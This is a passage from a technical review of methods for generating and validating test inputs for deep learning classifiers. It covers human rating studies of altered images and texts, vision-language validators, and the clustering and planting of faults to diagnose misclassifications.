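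Newer generative networks produce much better images. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic algorithm with variational autoencoders, GANs (trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones) and a diffusion model (trained to turn noise into an image step by step). The algorithm minimised the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, keeping the 10 best of 25 latent codes in each round. If a round brought no improvement, the algorithm doubled the size of its random changes. It kept every number in the code within the range seen in training. The search stopped at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds.

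Maryam and colleagues did not use automatic validators because these check only whether a picture resembles the training data and ignore its label. They hired 364 raters instead, two per picture. The table shows the percentage of misclassified pictures that were valid and had kept their label, for the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Pictures | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
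| Handwritten digits | 36 | 44 | 14 |
| House numbers | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7 | 43 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64 | 27 | 53 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60 | 44 | 86 |

These percentages are fairly strict, because a picture that divided the raters stays in the total and counts against the generator. Even allowing for that, only 4 of the 95 failures the diffusion model produced on house numbers were true misclassifications. With steps a tenth of the size, 15 of 66 were, but on CIFAR-10 the larger steps did slightly better. The autoencoder's good results on ImageNet come from only 14 and 25 pictures, because the classifier didn't recognise most of the autoencoder's seeds. Mzoughi and colleagues couldn't get Sinvad's autoencoder to work on ImageNet at all.

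Generated seeds also have less certain labels. The autoencoder starts from a real, labelled picture, but a GAN or diffusion model starts from random numbers and an instruction to draw, say, a teddy bear. Maryam and colleagues keep the image as a seed if the classifier under test labels it "teddy bear". No person has confirmed that label, so if a transformed version is later judged not to show a teddy bear, the seed may not have shown one either.

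Making the pictures more typical is one way to get more of them accepted. Merabishvili and colleagues pull each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the pictures unchanged, and setting $\psi = 0$ makes them all the same. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures at $\psi = 1$ and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. But the accepted pictures also became more alike, with the average LPIPS distance between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. This is similar to the problem with the validators, because a picture close to the average is easier to recognise but less likely to show anything unusual.

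The best published result is in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network by following the gradient until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label. A penalty on pixel differences keeps the picture close to the original drawing. Raters still saw the original object in 79% of HyNeA's pictures, compared with 46% for the diffusion search by Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry. Mimicry mixes the latent codes of two classes, so its pictures tend to move away from the original label.

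The lead over Mimicry is too big to dismiss, but the study is small. It had 20 raters, and their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They saw 20 pictures each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only 4 from the diffusion search, all teddy bears or pizzas, so the 46% is weak evidence about that method in general.

Weissl and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute for the raters. They varied how fast HyNeA adjusts its network and found that a score called FID tracked people's ratings of realism across these settings, with a rank correlation of 0.82. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so a tester can use it to choose a setting but not to judge whether a particular picture is a fair test.

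### Vision-language models as validators

Unlike the other filters, a vision-language model can in principle name what a picture shows. It was also trained on far more kinds of pictures than the classifier, so it should be less likely to reject a sign because of fog.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) built such a model into their tool, Detect. The tool changes one feature of a generated face at a time, such as the eyebrows or the glasses, and checks how a classifier for glasses responds. The vision-language model receives the original picture, the changed picture and a map of the differences, and decides whether the change affects the glasses. It also relabels pictures near the point where the classifier changes its answer.

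To test this, Chen, Weissl and Stocco compared seven models with 69 people who answered 1,069 questions. On relabelling, six of the seven models came close to the level of agreement among people. Deciding whether a change was relevant was harder. The researchers chose a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, as the best compromise between accuracy, cost and speed.

This is encouraging, but whether a face has glasses is an easy question, and neither job required the model to reject a picture that fits no label. Chen and colleagues don't rely on general-purpose models where the labels need expert knowledge, as in medical images, and they skipped the relevance check for dog breeds. In their repair experiment, they retrained the classifier on pictures that included some relabelled by the vision-language model, and the classifier's accuracy on a held-out set of generated pictures rose from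 93.5% to 100%. But the vision-language model had also labelled the held-out set, so the gain partly measures how well the classifier learned to reproduce that model's labels.

A vision-language model can also share the weaknesses of the network under test. BLIP and CLIP, whose outputs changed under small zooms and shifts of underwater photographs, are vision-language models, although older and smaller than the ones in Detect. If a blur makes both the classifier and the validator mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the tester will wrongly conclude that the true label has changed and discard a real misclassification. Testers can at least avoid steering the validator towards an answer by withholding the seed's label and showing it only the changed picture, a list of classes and a "none of these" option.

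Even a very good validator lets through many unfair tests when true misclassifications are rare. Suppose 8 in 100 reported failures are true, as with Sinvad's house numbers, and the validator classifies 95% of the true failures and 95% of the others correctly. Out of 1,000 failures, it accepts 76 of the 80 true ones and 46 of the 920 others. People can easily look through the remaining 122 pictures, but 38% of them are still unfair.

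## Asking people whether a found input is a fair test

The correct label of a blurred traffic sign is whatever people who know traffic signs would call it. A filter can only predict their answer, so the tester eventually has to ask people to label some of the inputs that the search found.

### Three questions that are easy to mix up

Asking raters whether an input is "a fair test" invites confusion, because the phrase covers three separate questions:

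- Can you name what this is?
- Is it still what the seed was?
- Could it occur in use?

The answers often differ for the same input. These invented examples all start from a photograph of a road sign:

| Changed picture | Can people name it? | Still what the seed was? | Could it occur? | What a wrong answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in light fog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counts against the network for any purpose |
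| Stop sign turned green | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Useful for debugging, little use for safety |
| Speed-limit 30 that dirt has turned into an 80 | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, since "80" is what people read too |
| Sign completely covered by snow | No | No answer | Yes | Tests whether the car slows down, not the classifier |
| Coloured static | No | No answer | No | Nothing |

The same thing happens with text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of film reviews that a program altered by swapping words. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still praise, though hardly anyone would write it. In another, a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling became "pompous enough". This removes much of the praise, so a network that switches from "positive" to "negative" may be right.

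*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests networks on images that may look unnatural but that people classify consistently. The category boundaries of four networks trained to resist attacks differed markedly from people's, so such networks are poor substitutes for human raters.

Raters may also notice a change that makes no difference to the label. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely spotted the smallest pixel changes, but picked out over 80% of the altered pictures when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The paper describes changes of that size as too obvious for a successful attack, which is reasonable if a human operator is watching. But whether people notice the change matters little in a safety test, because the network should still classify correctly in obvious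 conditions such as dusk.

Ordinary raters can usually say what a picture shows, but they are less likely to know how often a camera bracket works loose. People who know the equipment and where it is used are therefore better able to judge whether an input could occur. Text is an exception, because most readers have some idea of what other people write.

### Setting up the ratings

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran one of the larger rating studies, with a design worth copying. They asked 378 people about short reviews of films and businesses, some untouched and some altered by one of nine word-swapping programs. Every alteration had made a network misjudge whether the review was positive or negative.

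For a task like this, crowd workers are good enough. People with limited, professional and native English all gave the expected label between 71% and 73% of the time. They differed more in how readily they suspected that a computer had altered the text, and the professional group was the most suspicious. Other tasks need expert labellers. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical diagnosis and protein structure prediction as examples.

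Between these extremes, the tester can train crowd workers. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave each worker 20 practice items and showed the correct answer after each one. Only those who got at least 85% right went on to rate altered texts.

Raters shouldn't see the network's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will label an image, even when the image looks like television static. Someone who sees the words "speed limit" beside a smeared sign may well read it as a speed limit sign. Raters shouldn't see the seed's label either, for the same reason. They can name what they see, and the tester can compare their answers with the seed's label afterwards.

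Raters need to see both versions side by side to judge whether a text has kept its meaning, and the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". They avoided asking how similar the two texts were, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. Raters should see the pair only after they have labelled the altered text on its own. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had different workers judge sentiment and naturalness, which keeps one judgement from influencing the other.

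Raters should also see unaltered seeds as a control, because people make mistakes on those too. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, raters gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The 71.9% should be compared with 88.8%, not with 100%. In this part of the study, each person saw five altered and five original texts, and never two versions of the same text.

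The difference between those two percentages can have more than one cause. Suppose the swaps reversed the sentiment of a share $q$ of the altered reviews, and raters read the reversed ones as accurately as the originals. Then

$$0.888\,(1-q) + 0.112\,q = 0.719$$

and $q$ is about 22%. Now suppose instead that the swaps made some reviews unreadable and raters guessed, getting half of those right. In that case about 44% must have been unreadable. Raters could only answer "positive" or "negative", so the labels alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

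*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with machines on images made to fool the machines depended partly on which answers the experimenters offered. Some participants apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, the agreement fell almost to chance. A "none of these" option would have helped, partly because it keeps people from giving an answer they don't believe.

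Attention checks identify careless raters by using items that nobody who is reading could get wrong. Answers to the unaltered seeds show how hard the task is for raters who are paying attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues accepted paid participants only if they passed two attention checks. Testers should never exclude people for giving unusual answers to the altered inputs, because the study is meant to measure those answers.

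Several people should rate each input. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. But mistakes on a borderline picture are related, because all the raters are struggling with the same unclear image. For those pictures, more raters help by showing how opinion divides.

To measure agreement, testers often use Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

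$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two raters of the same input agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if the same answers were assigned at random. Suppose raters agree 80% of the time. If half of all answers are "fair" and half "unfair", $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6, which is respectable. If 90% of the answers are "fair", $P_e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is $-0.11$, slightly worse than chance. In that case, every "unfair" answer came from a pair that disagreed.

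Finally, the tester should write down a rule for handling disagreements before seeing any answers. Jacobsen and colleagues showed people 100 handwritten digits after changing a few pixels in each to make it look like a different digit. At least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for 48 of them and on the old label for 34, while the other 18 had no consensus. Yet they report a success rate of 55%, apparently because they counted the most common answer even when fewer than 70% of raters chose it. Either rule is defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the answers could pick the one that gives the preferred result.

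### From a sample to all the failures

Suppose a search has found 1,000 failures. The tester draws 200 at random, has five people rate each one, and they judge 140 to be fair tests. That is 70%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} = 0.032$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%, so roughly 640 to 760 of the 1,000 failures are fair. (Correcting for the fact that the sample is a fifth of the whole list narrows this only slightly.)

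The sample has to be random. A search often lists its failures in order of discovery or size, and the 200 smallest changes are probably fairer than the rest. Programs that rank inputs for labelling cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues' method puts the inputs that a network has most likely misclassified at the top. This saves labelling work when a tester is looking for mistakes, but the top 200 wouldn't represent the other 800.

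The interval also reflects only random sampling error. It doesn't account for differences between searches or for mistakes by the raters. If the raters recognised only 95% of the untouched seeds, they probably rejected some fair tests as well, and the true share may be nearer 74% (0.70 divided by 0.95).

Disagreement can matter more than either of these. Suppose raters clearly rejected 35 of the 60 inputs they didn't accept and split over the other 25. If the tester discards the disputed inputs, the share of fair tests rises from 70% to 80% (140 out of 175), even though no answers changed. It is more informative to report that 70% were fair, 17.5% unfair and 12.5% disputed.

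Discarding inputs that people disagree about also removes the cases where people start to struggle. A self-driving car will encounter signs that are hard to read at dusk, and its designers need to know whether the network gives a confident answer where people hesitate. They can't learn this from a report that includes only the easy pictures.

Selecting items by rater agreement also makes the ratings look more reliable than they were. Wang and colleagues kept an altered text only if at least four of five raters gave it the original label. Across their five language tasks, kappa was between 0.11 and 0.38 before this selection and between 0.44 and 0.67 after it. Removing items that people disagree on necessarily raises agreement. The selection is sensible for a benchmark, which needs one right answer per item, but the higher kappa isn't evidence that the original set was clear.

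*TF-Attack* (2024) reports that ten crowd workers correctly judged 93% of original film reviews and 87% of altered ones. However, its averages leave out data with "large differences", so the true gap may be larger than six points, and readers can't tell by how much.

### What raters made of altered text

Some of the best evidence on how automatic checks compare with human judgement comes from work on text. Many programs that attack language models replace words with supposed synonyms and use a similarity score to reject bad swaps, so every altered text they return has passed that check.

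Morris and colleagues examined two of these programs. TextFooler replaces the most important words first, while GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm. For each combination of program and text collection, they took 100 successful alterations and collected ten ratings of whether each one preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 that they had proposed. Raters often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

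In another task, people guessed whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered. They judged 57% of TextFooler's reviews to be altered, but also 19% of the untouched ones.

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three collections of reviews, and the share of reviews on which the program could fool the network fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. This is strong evidence that loose limits had produced most of the earlier successes. But the stricter thresholds probably rejected some harmless swaps too, so some of the lost successes may have been fair.

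The original check on TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), was much smaller. Two judges per task rated each of 100 altered sentences as similar to its source, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues consider this kind of wording too generous.

The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers more programs and treats the questions separately. It reports clarity and preserved meaning as average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

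| Program | Expected label (%) | Suspected as altered (%) | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
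| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Untouched originals | 88.8 | 21.4 | 3.44 | |

Keeping the label is different from looking natural. TextFooler's reviews kept their sentiment almost as often as the originals did, yet people found most of them suspicious. BAE's reviews raised less suspicion, but raters gave them the expected label only slightly more often than chance. CLARE did equally badly on labels even though its texts were among the clearest, so it probably changed what many reviews said rather than making them unreadable.

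Altering more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no detectable effect on whether people gave the expected label. A search for the fewest swaps may therefore find texts that are clearer and less suspicious but no fairer as tests.

Grammar checkers weren't a good substitute for readers. People who compared the original and altered texts reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered ones, while a checker found errors in only 17.7%. The texts were all in English and at most 50 words long, and results might differ for longer or more formal writing.

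A word swap that is fair for one task can be unfair for another. *AdvExpander* (2020) used three raters per item to check TextFooler on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. People's accuracy on the altered pairs dropped to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". That swap can change whether two questions match, though it would hardly affect whether a review is positive.

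In an altered review from the paper by Morris and colleagues, a synonym in the wrong sense turns a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts replacements into different forms of the same word, synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, antonyms and others. *TaeBench* (2024) cites that paper and the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues as evidence that a large share of the replacement words are invalid.

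Wang and colleagues give the highest figure, reporting that around 90% of the altered texts from existing programs change the meaning or mislead people. But automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of those texts before people saw them, either because they didn't fool other networks or because they changed too many words. Of the remaining texts, raters failed to agree on 30% to 40%, and another 20% to 30% had changed their label. If those shares refer to the texts that people saw, 50% to 70% of those texts were unusable, which is still a large share.

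Since then, researchers have mostly run smaller checks on particular programs. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) had two linguists choose the better of two alterations. A quarter of the items went to both linguists so that the researchers could measure agreement. This is a good way to compare programs, but even the better alteration may be bad.

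*LBA* (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge altered texts. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, while the score for whether altered reviews had kept their meaning was between 61% and 66% for the five attacks. A model's judgments can't replace human ratings, but this gap resembles the one found with human raters.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. It used large language models to help rewrite texts to evade detectors of machine-written text. Three people checked 300 of the rewrites and judged at least 92% to be fluent and faithful to the topic, with a kappa of 0.71. The result may be this good because language models rewrite text better than programs that swap single words. But a rewrite can stay on topic and still reverse the opinion, so someone testing a sentiment classifier would also have to ask whether the opinion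 had stayed the same.

### When people are unreliable or have no single answer

Pictures made to fool networks can also influence people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse, for example, a cat with a dog. They showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, then showed flickering patterns to interrupt visual processing. As a control, they flipped the pixel changes upside down before adding them, which makes a picture just as noisy but hardly affects the networks.

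In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate with the altered pictures than with untouched ones, and 22 of the 35 were also less accurate with the altered pictures than with the control. In another test, both answer choices were wrong, so people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the alteration's target class more often than chance would predict.

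People generally weren't fooled when they had unlimited time, so the simplest precaution is to let raters view each picture for as long as they want and to pay enough per item that they don't rush. The 2,000-person experiment on tolerable change showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, which is suitable for testing what people see at a glance but not for deciding a final label.

Elsayed and colleagues also had to explain how people could be wrong if human judgement defines the right answer. They treated the unaltered picture's label as correct, relying on people with unlimited time to still give the altered picture that label. They acknowledge that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time would need another way to decide which label is correct.

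Later work suggests that this problem is real. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle changes to images influence people as well as machines. *L-WISE* (2024) describes work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small, targeted changes made people see an object of a different category. If careful raters all see the new category, the tester should treat the label as changed, however few pixels differ.

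An expert such as a radiologist knows more about scans than a crowd worker does but costs more, and two radiologists may still read a faint shadow differently. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per rating of preserved meaning, so 1,000 ratings, five for each of 200 inputs, would cost $60 at that rate. A specialist who needs three minutes per scan would spend 50 hours on 1,000 ratings. For that kind of task, it may be better to have one expert rate every input, a second rate a random quarter, and a third rate those on which the first two differ.

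Experts will still disagree about some inputs, however carefully they look, because those inputs have no single correct label. Control pictures help to identify these cases. In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, every rater correctly labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the lack of consensus on 18 of the altered ones. The alteration most likely produced shapes between two digits.

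A network's uncertainty is different from disagreement among human raters. Li and colleagues call an input ambiguous when the network's internal representation of it lies between two classes, but people may find the same picture clear. A network can also be very confident about a shape that raters disagree on.

When an input is ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the tester should keep all the raters' answers instead of reducing them to a majority label. If the network outputs "7", a label no rater chose, it has made a mistake even though nobody can say which label was correct.

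## Telling robustness failures from serious faults

The failures left after filtering and rating are true misclassifications. Each may be an isolated error on an unusual picture or a sign of a fault that will cause errors in everyday use.

### Many failures from one fault

DeepTest reported thousands of failures in one network under fog, and a single weakness probably caused them. Because many failures can share a cause, a network with 600 failures may need fewer repairs than one whose 30 failures have ten causes.

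The number of failures also depends on what the tester counts. Mzoughi and colleagues reported two rates for each tool they compared: the share of seeds for which the tool found at least one misclassification, and the share of all generated pictures that the network misclassified. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a misclassification for 72% of seeds, but the network misclassified 6% of the generated pictures. Sinvad scored 100% on both rates for ImageNet, but its pictures were invalid, and some were all black.

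### Grouping failures by likely cause

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. Their method has three steps:

1. **Feature extraction.** VGG16, an image-recognition network, turns each misclassified picture into 512 numbers that describe what it shows. The program adds two more, the correct label and the network's wrong answer.
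2. **Dimensionality reduction.** An algorithm called UMAP compresses the 514 numbers into fewer, keeping similar pictures close together. Groups are hard to find in the full list because the pictures are spread too thinly.
3. **Density-based clustering.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for crowded regions separated by sparse ones. Each crowded region becomes a group, or cluster, and the program sets aside pictures in the sparse regions as noise.

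Each cluster then counts as one fault. A digit reader with 8,055 wrong answers on its training pictures and 1,215 on its test pictures had 85 clusters, so on average roughly a hundred wrong answers shared a cluster. (The reader was only 87.85% accurate, which is poor for handwritten digits.)

To check whether the members of a cluster share a cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of a network's ten largest clusters, they added 85% of the cluster to the original training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. They did this five times per cluster. The original networks had misclassified all of the pictures in these clusters.

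| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster (%) | Accuracy on other clusters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6 | 27.7 |
| ResNet20 | 69.0 | 29.8 |

Retraining on part of a cluster helped much more with the rest of that cluster than with other clusters. This is good evidence that the failures in a large cluster can be repaired together, which is what a developer most needs to know, but weaker evidence that they share a cause. Pictures in a cluster look alike and tend to have the same correct label, so extra examples would probably help with the rest whatever had gone wrong. Some of the improvement on other clusters may also be chance, since a network retrained on the same data makes a somewhat different set of mistakes. Retraining without any added pictures would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

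The number of clusters also depends on the settings, such as HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose their settings by using two standard measures of how well the clusters separate and by inspecting the results. They found 187 clusters for one network and 177 for the other but tested only the largest ones by retraining, and the small ones may be less coherent.

They grouped failures on unaltered pictures, but a search can produce many failures by transforming one photograph. If it finds 50 this way, they will all look alike and may form a cluster because they share a photograph rather than a fault. Testers can avoid this by keeping one failure per seed photograph, or by adding the transformations and their strengths to the features used for grouping.

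Someone has to inspect the images in a cluster to work out what the failures have in common. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents a tool called SAFE, with which engineers inspect a few images from each cluster. For a network that estimates head pose, one cluster showed faces with a hidden eye. Two others showed poses close to the border between two classes, which were missing from the training set. An earlier tool, HUDD, groups failures by which neurons mattered most to the wrong answer. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) reports that in one case study, 13 of 15 clusters matched a likely cause that the researchers had listed from their knowledge of the task. There is no standard method, and *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*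 (2023) compares 99 variants of these two tools.

Some systems leave a written record of their intermediate steps, which makes the causes of their failures easier to trace. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. They looked in each of 384 failed runs for the earliest error that the agent never corrected. Of the failures they could classify, 65.6% began when the agent broke the question into smaller ones, 24.2% during the web search and 10.2% in the final reasoning. An image classifier produces no such record, so testers have to infer causes from groups of failures.

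### Using the groups to choose what to label

*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses the same clusters to evaluate methods of choosing pictures for people to label. A team that can label only 100 of 10,000 pictures wants those 100 to reveal as many different faults as possible. Clustering gave 319 faults for a CIFAR-10 network, 690 for one that sorts similar pictures into 100 classes, and 5,801 for an ImageNet network.

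Their tool, CAFD, predicts which pictures the network will get wrong. It combines the network's scores, the labels of similar training pictures and a new measure called the concept failure ratio. A vision-language model first assigns each picture the ten concepts that fit it best. For each concept $k$, the program then calculates

$$\mathrm{CFR}(k) = \frac{\text{misclassified training pictures with concept } k}{\text{all training pictures with concept } k}$$

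If 200 training pictures contain snow and the network misclassifies 30 of them, the ratio for snow is 0.15. A high ratio is a useful lead because it points to a feature we can name, but it doesn't prove that snow causes the errors. Snowy pictures may also be darker, or come from one badly calibrated camera.

Each method's score is the number of distinct faults it found, divided by the smaller of the number of labelled pictures and the total number of faults. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, CAFD found 75 faults and scored 0.75, while the next best method found 68 and scored 0.68. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues call this a 22% improvement because they divide the gain by the gap between the lower score and a perfect score, $0.07 / 0.32$. CAFD had the highest score in all 18 comparisons, but its lead was sometimes only 0.02 or 0.03.

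They acknowledge that such fault estimates are approximate. Their estimate of 319 faults is far above the 177 and 187 that Aghababaeyan and colleagues found for two other CIFAR-10 networks, but the third network may just have more small clusters rather than more defects.

### Faults that developers know about

To recognise a serious fault, it helps to know what faults in these systems usually are. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* lists 92 types, drawn from code repositories, a programmers' question site and interviews with 20 developers. The two kinds of source gave very different pictures:

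| Fault | Mentions in code and online questions | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrays of the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |

An array of the wrong shape often stops the program, so nobody needs a search to find it. With the other faults, the network can still run and usually give the right answer. These faults rarely appear in online questions, probably because a stranger can't fix somebody else's data, but a search over transformations might reveal them.

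Wrong labels tend to cause errors in one direction. If some stop signs in the training set are labeled "speed limit", the network will tend to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, but not the reverse. When a kind of picture is missing from the training data, the failures share a condition, such as dusk or snow, and often affect several classes. A variant of this fault is unbalanced data, in which one class has too few examples.

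Preprocessing is everything the program does to a picture before passing it to the network, such as resizing it or rescaling its pixel values. One developer described loading data with the colour channels first instead of last, and the program ran anyway. Such a bug may affect every picture. If the bug is only in the finished product, the product will be less accurate than the network was in training, and processing the same picture with the training code will give a different answer.

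Quantisation can cause damage after training, because rounding the weights shifts every score slightly. If "stop" leads by 0.502 to 0.498, a small shift is enough to reverse the answer, and some such reversals are unavoidable. Ben Braiek and Khomh found them directly by comparing a version of the network with 32-bit weights to one with 16-bit weights. If the two versions also disagree on pictures that the original classified with a wide margin, the conversion probably contains a mistake.

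### Planting faults to see whether tests find them

The cause of a failure in a real network is usually uncertain, so researchers can damage a network on purpose and check whether a test reveals the damage. Some introduce the fault before training, for instance by changing labels or removing data. Others alter a trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights, which is much quicker.

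In *DeepMetis*, Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) planted faults before training, including wrong labels, missing data and unbalanced classes. They focused on faults that an existing test set had failed to reveal. They then used a search based on NSGA-II to look for inputs that networks without the faults handled correctly and networks with them did not. They trained several copies of each network because accuracy varies between training runs even without a fault.

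The new inputs raised the test sets' ability to detect planted faults by 63% on average. In a second experiment, Riccio and colleagues hid one fault from the search, and the inputs generated for the other faults revealed the hidden one 82% of the time. A search can therefore find inputs that expose faults the original test set misses. But their search needs an undamaged network for comparison, which a tester normally doesn't have. The hidden faults also came from the same catalogue as the others.

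In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared planted faults with 86 real bugs for which the repaired version was also available. They planted faults in each repaired version and recorded which test inputs each fault made the network get wrong.

The study used two measures, coupling strength and overlap. Suppose a planted fault causes errors on 40 test inputs and the real bug on 60, with 24 inputs in common. The coupling strength is the share of the planted fault's inputs that also reveal the real bug, here $24/40 = 0.60$. The overlap is the number of common inputs divided by the number that reveal either fault, here $24/(40+60-24) = 0.32$. The study's calculation uses probabilities instead of counts because each network was trained five times.

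Faults planted before training had the higher typical coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs and the higher overlap for 64. These counts include ties, but a separate statistical test that did not depend on how ties were counted also showed a clear difference. Even so, most kinds of these faults had a median coupling only slightly above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6. The match was weaker for the 19 bugs in training data, where the overlap was below 0.4.

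Good results on planted faults are therefore only moderate evidence that a test would find real ones, and the evidence is weakest for data faults. Real bugs are also messier than planted ones. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns several fault types to a single repair when, for example, the developer changed both the loss function and an activation function. Real bugs are scarce because few can be reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues cite one attempt in which only 3.48% of relevant GitHub reports were reproducible.

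Planting faults is still a good way for a team to check its procedure. The team can mislabel some stop signs in a copy of its training data, train a network on that copy, and run the usual search. If the failures don't point to stop signs, the procedure would probably also miss the same fault introduced by accident.

### Six questions about a failure

Testers can investigate one or two failures from each group, after removing the steps that don't contribute to the misclassification. The first four questions need no retraining, so they come before the fifth, which takes more work.

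1. **Does the failure recur across seeds?** The tester applies the same sequence to, say, 100 other seeds that the network classifies correctly, and checks that their labels survive. If many fail, the weakness is general. If none of the 100 fail, the true share is probably below 3%, and the original seed may simply have been close to another class.
2. **Is one small change enough?** A failure under slight darkening alone will meet far more everyday pictures than one that needs six changes in a particular order. It is also easier to explain. However, a long sequence can still matter if its steps go together in use, as rain, blur and low light do.
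3. **Do natural inputs of the same kind fail?** For a dusk failure, the tester collects real photographs taken at dusk and compares the error rate with that for daylight. A clear difference shows that the problem isn't just a product of the editing software. If the natural pictures cause no trouble, the simulated dusk may differ from the real thing in some way that confuses the network.
4. **Do other models fail too?** If networks built for the same task succeed, the task is possible and the fault lies in this network, its data or its code. If they all fail, they may share training data, or the picture may be harder than the raters' answers suggested. Shared failure is no excuse when people can read the sign easily.
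5. **Does more data of that kind cure it?** The tester retrains with extra pictures and tests on new seeds, since success on the added pictures could be memorisation. A second network, retrained without the extra pictures, serves as a control. A cure suggests missing data, though extra pictures can also outweigh wrong labels. If nothing improves, preprocessing and labels are the next things to check. The tester should also measure accuracy on untouched pictures, which fell when Hsiung and colleagues trained on composite changes.
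6. **What would the error cost in use?** The answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the wrong label, and no experiment on the network alone can supply it.

The answers can conflict, and adding them up into a score would hide the conflict. A failure on half the seeds may be harmless in a photo album, but a failure on even one seed in a hundred can be unacceptable in a medical device.

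### Three failures of the stop-sign network

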